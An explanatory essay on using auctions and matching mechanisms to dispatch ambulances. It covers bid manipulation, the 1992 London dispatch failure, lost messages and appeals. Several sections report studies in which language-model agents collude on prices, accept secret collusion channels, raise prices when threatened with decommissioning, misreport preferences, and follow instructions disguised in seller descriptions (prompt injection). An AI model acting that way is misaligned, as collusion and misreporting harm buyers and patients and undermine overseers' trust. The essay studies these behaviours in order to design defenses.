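Central allocation was the alternative to the bidding war, but it was slow, at least as the federal government ran it in 2020. HHS Office of Inspector General (2023), the watchdog for the federal health department, noted that some public health officials had criticized managers of the national stockpile for responding to states' requests without urgency. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that states had trouble tracking the requests they made through the federal government.

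An artificial currency would have removed the advantage of wealth, but someone would have had to control the supply first. Feeding America could require bids in shares, its artificial currency, because donors had given it the food. The masks belonged to sellers who wanted dollars, so the federal government or a group of states would have had to buy them before auctioning them for shares.

### A losing bidder can raise the price

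A bidder may misreport even when wealth plays no part. In the running example, C loses the VCG auction, which pays each winner the extra cost the others would bear if that winner were absent. Suppose C's agent reports 20 minutes for each call instead of 10 and 9. The best allocation still sends B to call 1 and A to call 2, for a total of 11 minutes, but the payments change.

| Ambulance | Best total without it | Cost to the others with it there | Payment | Payment if C is honest |
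|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| B | 24 | 5 | 19 | 8 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Without A, B would take call 1 and C would take call 2, which now appears to cost 6 + 20 = 26. Without B, A would take call 1 and C would take call 2, which appears to cost 4 + 20 = 24. The region now pays 39, up from 17, for the same 11 minutes of driving.

The proof that an agent can't gain by lying still holds, but it assumes that each agent bids independently. C neither gains nor loses from the mechanism itself, so if the owners of A and B secretly promise C's owner part of the extra 22, all three owners gain. The region can't see that the agents are coordinating their bids.

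A backup contract would limit the damage. Suppose the region has a standby vehicle that can reach either call within 12 minutes. Then A's payment can't rise above 12 or B's above 11, however much C exaggerates. The control room could also compare C's bid with its tracker, which would show C 9 or 10 minutes away. But a crew may know about a flooded road that the tracker misses. Bids are supposed to supply this kind of knowledge, and the control room can't easily check it without a second source.

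### One company under several names

A *false-name bid* is one that a bidder makes under an extra identity. The VCG rule is vulnerable to such bids because it calculates each winner's payment partly from the other bids, and the winning company may have placed some of those itself.

Suppose C is off duty, and one company owns both A and B, which can answer the two calls for a total of 5 + 6 = 11. A rival offers to take both calls together for 10 and won't take just one. If everyone bids honestly, the rival wins and receives 11, the cost of the next-best option.

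Now the company enters A and B as two unrelated bidders. A bids 1 for call 2, and B bids 1 for call 1. Their combined bid of 2 is lower than the rival's 10, so they win. A receives the cost of the best option without it, which is the rival's 10, minus B's bid of 1, for a payment of 9. B receives 9 for the same reason. The company collects 18 for work that costs it 11. The region pays 7 more than it would have under honest bidding, and the vehicles drive one minute longer than necessary.

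If the company had made the same low offer under one name, it would have received 10 and lost 1. The trick works because each identity receives credit for the other's false bid.

Anyone can create a new name for a software agent by starting another copy of the program, but fake ambulances are harder to create. A region could remove the gain in this example by requiring every bid to come from a licensed vehicle and treating all vehicles with the same owner as one bidder. This would be much harder after an earthquake, when volunteers and companies from elsewhere arrive with unregistered vehicles.

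### Language models as sellers

A simple bidding program inflates its bids only if someone programs it to. An agent built on a language model decides how to bid based on general instructions, such as to earn as much as possible, so researchers have tested whether these agents collude without being told to.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market in which five buyers and five sellers traded metal over 30 rounds. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade happens when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's price. Each lot was worth $80 to sellers and $100 to buyers, so the competitive price was $90. Sellers could message each other once per round, except in one set of sessions.

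| Condition for the sellers | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Messages | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an overseer watching for collusion | $86.24 |
| Messages, with a warning from the chief executive to keep profits up | $96.26 |
| Messages, with both the overseer and the warning | $96.16 |

Messages alone had a modest effect. The ranges of uncertainty for the first two prices overlap, and sellers who could talk made less total profit, about $451 compared with $613, perhaps because buyers refused their higher prices. The chief executive's threat to decommission agents that didn't maintain healthy profit margins had a much larger effect, and it cancelled out the benefit of the overseer.

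AI agents can reach high prices without communicating. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four agents set prices for 200 periods with no messages between them. In markets of four Claude agents, profits rose 79% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT agents gained nothing, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

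Mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude tended to be less collusive. Only markets with one agent from each company were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

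The information that agents receive also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices. When agents worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only periodically, competition pushed prices down toward cost. For an ambulance auction, this is an argument against publishing every bid. Feeding America, however, lets food banks see past winning prices so that small ones know how much to bid. An institution may have to choose between keeping bidding competitive and helping small bidders.

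High prices don't prove that agents have formed a cartel, a group that keeps prices up by punishing any member who undercuts the others. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. They counted the rival's response as enforcement if it was stronger than that of a firm maximizing its current profit and the cut was unprofitable. Of nine language-model setups that played the pricing game without special training, only one punished price cuts. Most of the others followed fixed habits, such as charging a particular price regardless of what the rival did.

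If high bids come from habit, a single honest competitor can win the work without retaliation, but if agents enforce a cartel, that competitor has to survive a price war. In the same paper, small models trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts. In four of nine training runs, copies of these models could then enforce high prices, though only weakly. A company that trains its bidding agent on past auctions could therefore create a problem that an untrained model doesn't have.

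*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies for collusion in a market of two DeepSeek agents. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging the agents for the expected damages from overpricing brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set random prices had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for such a market. An emergency service can't choose ambulances at random, but it could use its standby vehicle to similar effect, as a rival the other bidders can't make a deal with.

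Relying on the agents to refuse to cheat looks unwise. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games either a private channel to one other player or secret hints that only the pair would see. The offer described this as unfair to everyone else. Ten of twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but when the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. Several newer models showed the same pattern. The experiments used games, not dispatch, but a bidding agent could receive a similar offer from a competitor or through text planted in its inputs (prompt injection).

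In all the pricing studies, the same sellers competed for many rounds. A single ambulance auction offers fewer chances to coordinate, but a region's ambulance companies would meet in thousands of auctions a year.

### Matching without payments

Some mechanisms avoid payments by asking participants to rank their options. One is *deferred acceptance*, which assigns medical graduates to hospitals in the United States and could also assign patients to hospital beds. Each proposer submits a ranked list, and a computer program applies to the first choice on the proposer's behalf. Each recipient keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the others, and the program then applies to the rejected proposers' next choices. The process stops when there are no new rejections. A proposer can't gain by submitting a false list.

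*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, June 2026) tested whether language-model agents behave as the theory predicts. Five proposers and five recipients had to form pairs in a scenario about jobs, high school admissions or nursery school places. It compared five mechanisms with free negotiation, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and running 100 trials for each combination of settings. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible for agents to find a lie that would benefit them.

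A result counted as stable if no two agents would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with partners picked at random, no more than 60% of results were stable in any setting. Letting proposers choose whom to talk to worked better, with at least 99% of results stable in three settings, but the rate was usually below 70%.

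Agents submitted truthful lists under deferred acceptance 95% of the time on the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison with people, who had done so about 55% of the time. In another mechanism, where participants pick in random order and each can take the best option left, 99% to 100% of agents' lists were truthful, compared with 40% to 60% in earlier experiments with people.

The agents were much less truthful when lying could benefit them. Under the "Boston" mechanism, which fills places with first-choice applicants before it considers anyone else, many misreported their preferences and often got better partners by doing so. This is a good reason to choose rules under which agents do best by reporting their preferences truthfully, since language-model agents may exploit a loophole that most people would miss.

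Such rules still don't guarantee honesty. In a third mechanism, which lets participants trade priorities, reporting truthfully is the best strategy, but Gemini agents typically did so only 70% to 90% of the time. Agents were somewhat less truthful overall when the researchers described the task as a job market. Each agent submitted its list without talking to the others, so the study provides no evidence about collusion under these rules.

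### Agents with the same owner

Supporters of mechanisms can reply that most of these problems disappear when one institution owns every agent, because nobody then profits from a false bid or a second identity. This is convincing for simple programs that calculate a drive time and send it.

This argument is less convincing for language-model agents with targets in their instructions. The sellers that Agrawal and colleagues tested raised their prices sharply when their own management threatened them. If a station's agent reads that the station will close unless it meets the 8-minute target, it might overstate its drive time to difficult calls, although no study here has tested this. A service can avoid the risk by having the model read crews' notes and an ordinary program calculate the bid.

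Even without profits, each agency has patients it wants to help first. Suppose two trusts share their ambulances and the calls are equally serious, so the best allocation is the one with a total wait of 11 minutes. The trust responsible for call 1 exaggerates by claiming that a minute there counts three times as much. The mechanism then sends ambulance A to call 1. That trust's patient waits 4 minutes instead of 6, and the other trust's patient waits 9 instead of 5.

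If the second trust also multiplies its claim by three, the 11-minute allocation returns, and neither trust gains. But every call now looks urgent, so a real cardiac arrest no longer stands out. The hospitals that overused SECAmb's urgent transfer grade caused much the same problem, whatever their motives.

Feeding America largely avoids exaggerated claims of need by basing each food bank's budget on poverty in its area, which the food bank can't increase by asking for more. An emergency service could similarly give each agency a limited number of urgent claims, but the limit would be too low in a week when one town has a train crash. The service would need something like Feeding America's credit and appeals, with answers in seconds.

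Checking claims afterward is probably more practical. Crews learn how sick each patient was, so a region can compare their findings with each agency's urgent claims. Some overstatement will be honest, because a call-taker who isn't sure should lean toward caution. If one agency's claims are wrong far more often than its neighbors', the region could retrain its staff or reduce its funding. Giving less weight to its future claims would be simpler, but the next patient there would wait longer because of the agency's past claims.

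## What false data, lost messages and attacks do

A bid can be wrong even when no bidder wants to cheat. Trackers fail, tunnels block radio messages, and someone with no vehicle in the auction may tamper with other people's reports. Any of these can give the mechanism a *corrupted input*, a false report that looks like a true one.

### One false position

Suppose ambulance B's position feed puts it 2 minutes from call 2 when the drive really takes 12, and leaves its time to call 1 at 6. The mechanism sends A to call 1 and B to call 2, for an apparent total of 4 + 2 = 6 minutes but a true total of 4 + 12 = 16. Correct data would have led to the 11-minute allocation, and even the closest-vehicle rule would have given a total of 13. Schneider and colleagues calculated each bid from the vehicle's position, so in an auction like theirs a false position produces a false bid even if no one tampers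 with the bidding program.

The false figure could come from a broken tracker, from an old position if B has since driven away and its later messages were lost, or from someone who sent it on purpose. The patients wait 16 minutes in every case, but the causes need different defenses. Faults hit vehicles more or less at random. Message loss is worst where coverage is poor or when the network is busy, and the network is often busy when calls are coming in fastest. An attacker can pick the vehicle and the moment that do the most harm.

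Underestimating B's travel time can do more harm than overestimating it. If B looks too far away, the worst outcome is that the mechanism leaves it out, and the total rises from 11 minutes to 13. If B looks too close, the loss has no such limit. Any figure below 7 minutes for call 2 is enough to send B there, because A's 4 minutes plus 7 equals the best allocation's 11. If B were really 40 minutes away, the total would be 44.

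As with B's out-of-date tracker earlier, a dispatcher who relied on the same feed would probably miss the error. On the false data, the closest-vehicle rule also sends A to call 1 and B to call 2, so the dispatcher's choice would match the mechanism's and seem to confirm it. With dozens of vehicles on the map, the dispatcher would need a reason to radio B's crew. Somebody might wonder why if B's marker jumped across the city in a few seconds, but if the feed had frozen while B drove away, B would just look parked.

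### London, 1992

The London failure of 1992 began with errors of this kind. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) gives the fullest account. Under the old system, staff wrote each call on a paper form and put it on a conveyor belt. A colleague removed duplicates and passed the form to an allocator for one of London's three divisions, who chose a vehicle using handwritten notes of each vehicle's location. The new system was meant to track vehicles by radio and propose an ambulance for most calls, so that one person could handle a call from start to finish. It relied on crews to report their status by pressing buttons on a terminal.

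For months before the launch, staff ran the software partly by hand. It printed a paper copy of each call, and the allocators, who worked alongside radio operators, corrected vehicle records and overruled bad proposals. On the morning of October 26, managers removed the paper backup, moved staff to new positions in a rearranged room, and separated the allocators from the radio operators. Staff could now use only the vehicles that the computer proposed. The software still had 81 known problems, two of them in the second most serious category.

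The inquiry found that nobody had made a relevant change to the software in the weeks before. The difference was that people could no longer easily correct it.

At 7 a.m. there were few calls, and staff coped. As calls increased, so did the errors. Some crews forgot to press a button during a difficult case, pressed the buttons in the wrong order, or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. The radio system had black spots and clogged up when crews logged on at the start of a shift. The computer's record of which ambulances were free, and where, became less and less accurate.

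The errors then caused more errors. The software sent several ambulances to one incident, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. Since it listed some free vehicles as busy, it had to search farther away, which took more computing time. It put calls that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list. It also produced a warning for each inconsistency, and warnings that nobody dealt with produced more warnings, until they scrolled off the top of the screen. When an allocator selected a vehicle to check on it, the software blocked everyone else from using that vehicle. At one point staff cleared the warning queue to speed the system up, which probably left more calls without an ambulance.

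Patients who had waited too long called again, and average ringing times peaked at about 10 minutes. Most of the overload came from the system's own mistakes, although managers blamed unusually heavy demand. Crews carried fewer patients on each of those two days than the October average, and after adjusting for repeat calls, the inquiry put the number of calls only 6% above normal. The inquiry also thought the crews' frustration may have led them to make more errors with the buttons.

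The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed technically on October 26 and 27, because "the system did what it had been designed to do." The design needed near-perfect information, and the project team had not worked out what would happen with anything less. The inquiry considered the vehicle trackers about as reliable as any could be in a city, so the dispatch software should have coped with an occasional false position. On November 4, a minor programming error crashed the system, and the automatic switch to the backup failed because nobody had tested it properly. Operators went back to pen and paper, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

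Managers repeatedly accused some crews of misusing the system on purpose. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this and thought deliberate misuse could have been at most one cause among many. The question is hard to settle from the computer's records, because forgetting to press a button leaves the same trace as refusing to press it.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. *Safety failure*, an account on the website of Cambridge University's computer science department, repeats a belief that about 20 people died. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. The delays may still have caused deaths, since it is often impossible to prove that a patient would have survived if help had come sooner.

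The 1992 system was a central program that didn't use bids. An agent inside each vehicle would know the vehicle's position without relying on a central record, which would prevent some of these errors. But it would still have to send its bids over the same radio network, and the crew would still have to tell it when they were free.

### When messages get lost

In a contract net, A wins call 1 only if the announcement reaches A, A's bid reaches the manager and the award reaches A. If the network loses each message with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all three arrive is (1 − *p*)³. That is 73% when a tenth of messages get lost and 12.5% when half do. If A's bid gets lost, a slower ambulance takes the call. A lost award is worse, because the manager records the call as covered while A stays parked. A could confirm every award, but if a confirmation gets lost, the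 manager may send B to the same address.

Auctions without an auctioneer have a similar problem. If A's claim to call 1 never reaches B, both drive there.

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) measured how much such losses affect six decentralized methods. In the main test, four simulated robots had to visit ten targets on a grid. The test used 500 random layouts and 25 communication conditions. One condition had perfect communication, and the other 24 had eight levels each of random loss, loss in bursts, and loss that becomes more likely with distance.

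The robots could set off before they agreed on a plan, so disagreement mostly showed up as wasted travel. Averaged over the 24 imperfect conditions, the team's longest route was 24.5 steps under an evolutionary search called DGA, the best result, and 24.8 under a method called DMCHBA. PI, which has robots claim the targets that add least to their routes, was last with 29.1. When the aim was to minimize the team's total travel, PI's robots made an average of 3.4 visits per mission to targets that a teammate had already reached. Such duplicates would do more harm in an ambulance service than in a robot team, since a second ambulance at one address can't answer another call.

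A separate test of 100 scenarios measured whether the robots could agree on a complete plan before moving. Each target had to appear in the plan exactly once, and the plan had to stay unchanged over several rounds of messages. Each attempt had a limit of 500 rounds. The test left out the simplest auction, which plans only one target per robot at a time.

| Method | How it works | Stable plans, no loss | Stable plans, half of messages lost | Computing time, 10 targets | Computing time, 50 targets |
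|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | Robots exchange bids on bundles of targets | 98 | 9 | 0.09 s | 310 s |
| PI | Robots claim the targets that add least to their routes | 70 | 3 | 0.17 s | 61 s |
| DGA | Robots evolve whole-team plans and share them | 100 | 4 | 1.35 s | 16 s |
| HIPC | Robots predict their teammates' plans, then resolve conflicts | 100 | 100 | 0.05 s | 2.9 s |
| DMCHBA | Each robot solves the whole assignment problem itself | 100 | 100 | 0.005 s | 0.15 s |

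The computing times are medians for all four robots together, measured on a laptop with no message loss. ACBBA adapts the consensus-based bundle algorithm of Choi and colleagues to robots whose messages aren't synchronized. It needed more than five minutes to plan for 50 targets entirely in advance, longer than A's whole drive to call 1. In complete missions with 50 targets, where robots planned a few moves at a time, it used 0.26 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.96 for DMCHBA and 37 for DGA.

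HIPC and DMCHBA did so well partly because every robot began the test with the same correct list of targets and starting positions. DMCHBA sent no coordination messages in this test, so none could be lost. Each robot worked out the same answer from the same data. The agents for A, B and C could do this too if each had all six drive times.

This method depends on every agent having the same data. Suppose the agents for A and C receive the false figure of 2 minutes, while B's agent has the true figure of 12. A's agent works out that A should take call 1 and B call 2, so A drives to call 1. B's agent works out the reverse, so B also drives to call 1. C's agent works out that C isn't needed, and nobody goes to call 2. Lott and Honary dropped messages but never falsified them, so their results don't show which method works best with false data.

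### Attacks on agents that read text

An ordinary bidding program reads only numbers and codes, so an attacker has to falsify those. An agent built on a language model also reads descriptions, notes and messages, so an attacker can also try to influence it with words.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a simulated market where they searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions and paid on customers' behalf. In one experiment, sellers tried to manipulate these agents through their business descriptions, with methods that ranged from invented awards to text disguised as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant too, although disguised instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and disguised instructions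 often diverted all their payments to the seller who used them.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But a service would have to test the model it plans to use, and test it again after every update.

The same researchers found a weakness that exists even without an attacker. Customers' agents usually accepted the first offer. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time and third offers rarely did, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. GPT-4.1 compared offers most when it was hiring contractors, and it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. If a dispatching agent did this and C's offer for call 1 arrived first, C would take 10 minutes to reach that patient. A would then take call 2, and the total would be 15 minutes. Someone who could slow down other bidders' messages could decide who wins without falsifying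 anything.

A service can avoid this problem by having an ordinary program collect bids until a deadline and then compare them. The service would have to choose the deadline. The contract net allows a manager to accept a satisfactory bid early, which may be sensible for a cardiac arrest if people have decided in advance what counts as satisfactory.

Most of the agents also made worse choices when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker might do damage just by flooding a language-model dispatcher with plausible offers.

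An attacker can manipulate an agent without giving it instructions or false figures. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) had language-model agents set prices for competing firms and changed only how one firm's agent received its market data. They reformatted numbers, reordered entries, or added a sentence of commentary. The agent already had all the figures that determined demand, so the commentary gave it no new information.

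A pessimistic sentence had the largest effect. On a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the monopoly profit, profit fell from 0.61 to −1.88 in GPT-4o's market and from 0.72 to −0.41 in Claude Haiku 4.5's. Larger models were not consistently safer. The effect also spread to firms whose data was untouched. In two-firm markets, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as far as the target's, because its agent responded to the target's new price. A rule-based program was unaffected because it never read the commentary.

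Emergency agents would not be setting prices, and it is not known how much wording would distort an estimate of drive time. But the main reason to use a language model in dispatch is to read crews' notes. Even if an ordinary program calculates the bids, a wrong or planted note could still mislead the model.

### How far an error spreads

A false report does more harm if many agents rely on it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in teams of language-model agents built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the claim, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the work.

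The network's shape mattered most in teams where one coordinator exchanges messages with several workers. When the claim started with the coordinator, it reached every agent in both frameworks of this kind. When it started with a worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in one and 15.9% in the other.

This seems to conflict with the result from Kim and colleagues, whose teams with a central coordinator amplified errors less than other teams did. Both can be true because the errors started in different places. In their teams, the coordinator checked the workers' output, so it could stop a worker's mistake before others used it. Nobody could do the same for a mistake by the coordinator.

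In a team of one coordinator and nine workers, an error that is equally likely to start with any of the ten reaches, on average, roughly 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 9.7%, or 19% of the team. An attacker who can choose where to start will target the coordinator and reach everyone. Central checking therefore protects well against random faults but poorly against targeted attacks, unless something else also checks the coordinator.

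Xie and colleagues also give a condition for when a small error starts to grow:

*βρ* > *δ*

Here *β* is the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim makes its reader adopt it, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The *spectral radius*, *ρ*, measures how strongly the network passes messages around. It is 3 for a coordinator exchanging messages with nine workers and 9 for ten agents that all read each other's messages.

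When the researchers fitted this model to their experiments, *β* was between 0.37 and 0.92 and *δ* was at most 0.025, so agents almost never corrected themselves. Better correction alone wouldn't help enough, because even if agents dropped the false claim half the time in every round, it would still spread through the team with a coordinator unless *β* were below about 0.17. Stopping agents from accepting a false claim is more effective than persuading them to abandon it later. Xie and colleagues treat the condition as a guide for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction.

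In a dispatch system without language models, the common point of failure is usually shared data. A faulty tracker distorts one ambulance's bids. But if the road map that every agent uses shows a closed bridge as open, the bids for every vehicle that would cross it will be wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

### Defenses and their limits

Digital signatures are a sensible first step. A signature on each report can prove that it came from B's device and that nobody changed it in transit, and a time stamp inside the signed message stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. This keeps out impostors, but B's device can still sign a false position. In London in 1992, a signature would still have been valid when a crew had taken a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

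*Robust aggregation* combines several reports so that a few false ones can't change the result much. Suppose the tracker puts B's drive to call 2 at 2 minutes, the crew estimates 12, and the location of the crew's phone implies 13. The median is 12, so the mechanism finds the 11-minute allocation. If no more than *f* of 2*f* + 1 estimates are false, the median stays within the range of the rest. With only two estimates, the control room can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

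The estimates have to be independent, however. If the phone and the tracker both use the same disrupted satellite signal, two of the three estimates will be 2 minutes, and so will the median. There may also be only one source, as when only the crew knows that a nurse is about to take over their patient.

Plausibility checks can flag impossible or unlikely reports, such as a vehicle moving faster than any ambulance could, a position that hasn't changed for too long, or a bid that doesn't match the tracker. The response should depend on how suspicious the report is. Suppose the feed puts B 2 minutes from call 2, but there is a chance *p* that the drive really takes 12.

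| Response | Total minutes if the report is true | Total minutes if it is false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the report | 6 | 16 | 6 + 10*p* |
| Leave B out | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Ask the crew by radio | 7 | 12 | 7 + 5*p* |

Asking delays both ambulances by half a minute, because A's destination depends on the answer, and is worth doing if *p* is above 20%. Leaving B out is never the best choice, and it is worse than trusting the report unless *p* is above 70%. Automatically rejecting every odd report would therefore waste ambulances, and radioing about every report would waste time. The checks are useful if they pick out the few reports that have a real chance of being false. A patient attacker could stay just inside the limits, and an honest crew that has found a shortcut may break them.

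Lee and Park tried two defenses for language-model agents. Deleting the commentary before the agent saw it brought the GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 markets back to roughly their normal level, and the GPT-4o markets most of the way. Limiting the prices an agent could set worked less well, and with Haiku the outcome was worse than with no defense. Deletion worked because the researchers knew the commentary was worthless, but an emergency service that deleted its crews' notes would also lose their warnings about flooded roads.

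A simple classifier could also detect manipulation from the models' internal activations, separating manipulated inputs from normal ones perfectly in all 11 cases tested. However, it had been trained on the same kinds of manipulation it was tested on, and it recognized that an input had changed, not that it was false.

Xie and colleagues built software that sits between agents, splits each message into separate claims and blocks those that contradict confirmed facts. It can also look for evidence on uncertain claims. Depending on the setting, 89% to 94% of runs avoided a corrupted result, compared with 32% when each agent only reviewed its own work. When the software still checked messages but couldn't block them or send them back, only 3% of runs avoided a corrupted result. Warnings would probably also do little good if a dispatcher received them but couldn't stop a vehicle in time.

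The layer takes about 150 to 218 seconds per safely completed task. That is too long for choosing an ambulance but might be acceptable for reports on conditions that change over hours, such as which hospitals are full or which bridges are closed.

### Falling back on people

The last defense is to switch the mechanism off and dispatch by hand. London Ambulance Service had to do this at about half past midnight on New Year's Day 2017, according to its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017). An upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped the database from clearing out deleted records properly, and the dispatch system slowed until it was unusable.

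Staff had trained regularly for this and switched to paper. But the paper system couldn't keep up with the calls, which usually number more than 2,500 between midnight and 6 a.m. on New Year's Day, compared with 700 to 800 on an ordinary night. Neighboring services were busy with their own calls and could help only a little. London began redirecting calls automatically, and other agencies answered 494 of them. Engineers restarted the computer within 90 minutes, but it took another four hours to enter the paper records and return to normal.

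One patient died after a possible delay in treatment. The call was in the second most urgent category, and no ambulance was immediately available. When the patient got worse, the call-taker raised the priority, and an ambulance arrived 12 minutes later. An inquest was pending, so the service declined to comment on whether the delay mattered.

That April, the service worked on paper again for planned maintenance, from overnight until 1:30 p.m., with no measurable delays, mostly because there were fewer calls this time. A fallback that works on a quiet night can still fail in a disaster, so a service should test it at the call volume it expects on its worst day. Neighboring services can't help much if the same event keeps them busy.

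Human dispatchers also make errors. The 1993 inquiry found that London's old paper system relied on memory to spot duplicate calls, that vehicle locations reached the allocators slowly, and that queues formed at peak times while staff passed on instructions by voice. False calls can also deceive dispatchers. In December 2017, a hoax caller reported a killing at an address in Wichita, Kansas, and a police officer shot dead Andrew Finch, a resident who had nothing to do with the call. An auction would have sent officers to the same house, because the call itself was false.

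Someone also has to decide when to switch. In 2017 the computer had obviously stopped working, but on October 26, 1992, it kept running and proposing ambulances, so there was no clear moment to give up on it. A service could set thresholds in advance for the share of crews whose radioed position differs from the one on the map, the number of calls mistakenly sent two ambulances, or the number of callers who ring back to ask where their ambulance is. If a threshold is crossed, the service could return to the arrangement London used before the launch, in which people corrected the software's records and overruled its proposals, and keep paper for when the software stops altogether.

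## Whether an affected person can contest the outcome

A mechanism can have correct data, calculate properly and still send someone the slower ambulance. In the 11-minute allocation, B reaches call 1 after 6 minutes, although A is 4 minutes away. Caller 1 may want to know why A went elsewhere, and may want A instead.

*Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to learn why a decision was made, challenge it, and get it changed or remedied. It requires notice of the decision, a reason for it, someone with the power to change it, enough time to act, and a remedy if it is too late to change the decision.

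### What an emergency leaves room for

| Part | Before the ambulance arrives | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Unlikely, because caller 1 can't see where A is | Possible, if the service tells patients how it chose the vehicle |
| Reason | A sentence at most, while the call-taker is also giving first-aid advice | Possible in full, though it may reveal something about the other patient |
| Person with power | The dispatcher or a manager | A manager or a court, which can no longer redirect the ambulance |
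| Time | Less than a minute | Weeks or months |
| Remedy | A different vehicle | An apology, compensation or a better rule |

The time limit follows from the drive times. Suppose A has left for call 2, and caller 1 persuades someone to reverse the allocation *t* minutes later. If A has to return to its starting point first, it reaches caller 1 after 2*t* + 4 minutes. B would have arrived after 6 minutes, so the appeal helps caller 1 only if it succeeds in less than a minute. An appeal that succeeds after 30 seconds saves caller 1 one minute, but caller 2 then waits 9.5 minutes for C instead of 5 for A, without having been consulted.

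During those minutes, caller 1 can do more good by reporting new facts. If the patient stops breathing, the call-taker can raise the priority, as one did in London on New Year's Day 2017. This corrects the mechanism's inputs without changing its rules. Reporting new facts depends on someone answering the phone quickly, which often didn't happen during London's 1992 failure.

Urgent appeals can work where there is slightly more time. English hospitals began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024, after the death of Martha Mills, a 13-year-old whose doctors did not move her to intensive care despite her parents' concerns. The rule lets patients and families ask a separate team for a rapid review. NHS England counted about 4,900 calls under the rule between September 2024 and June 2025, and more than 200 of them led to potentially lifesaving interventions. But these patients were already in a hospital,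 and reviewing one patient seldom takes the only available help away from another. With A, the appeal is a request to take that help away from someone else.

### What caller 1 is disputing

The true reason for sending B is that sending A to call 1 would have raised the total from 11 minutes to 13. Caller 1 can accept every number in that sentence and still object, because the total treats a minute at call 1 as equal to a minute at call 2. As in the first example, putting more weight on minutes at call 1 changes which total is lower:

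| Weight on call 1 | B to call 1, A to call 2 | A to call 1, C to call 2 | Better for call 1 to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13 | B |
| 2 | 17 | 17 | Either |
| 3 | 23 | 21 | A |

The answer changes at a weight of 2, which is caller 2's extra wait divided by the time saved for caller 1, or (9 − 5) / (6 − 4). If call 1 was chest pain and call 2 a broken wrist, caller 1 has a good case. But nobody in the control room can settle the dispute, because someone chose the weight long before any agent sent a bid.

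Other objections concern facts. If B really needed more than 8 minutes to reach call 1, which a radio call to B's crew could confirm, sending A would have been better even with equal weights. If the service gives life-threatening calls a weight of 3 and a call-taker put call 1 in a lower category by mistake, a clinician could correct the category. An objection to the weight itself has to go to whoever sets the service's priorities. A complaints office that can only check the arithmetic would reject it, since the arithmetic was right.

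A service could at least report the flip point with each explanation. Caller 1 would learn that both calls counted equally, and that A would have come if call 1 had counted more than twice as much. Finding the flip point takes one division here. With dozens of vehicles, the service would have to rerun the calculation with different weights, which is easy to do the next day.

### Explanations from the agents

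*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for agents to answer questions about their own decisions. In a *contrastive query*, a user asks one agent why some variables have their current values instead of particular alternatives. The agent collects the relevant costs from the other agents in the query and compares the cost of the chosen values with the cost of the alternatives, holding every other variable fixed. An explanation is *valid* if the alternative's listed costs are at least as high as those of the actual choice.

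Suppose caller 1 asks A's agent why A isn't going to call 1. If the query changes only A's variable, A and B both go to call 1 and nobody goes to call 2, which a hard constraint forbids. This explanation is valid but doesn't address caller 1's question, because caller 1 never wanted call 2 to go unanswered. If the query has A and B exchange calls, the total is 4 + 12 = 16 minutes, compared with 11 for the current assignment. The alternative caller 1 has in mind involves all three ambulances, with A at call 1, C at call 2 and B standing by, and its total is 13 minutes.

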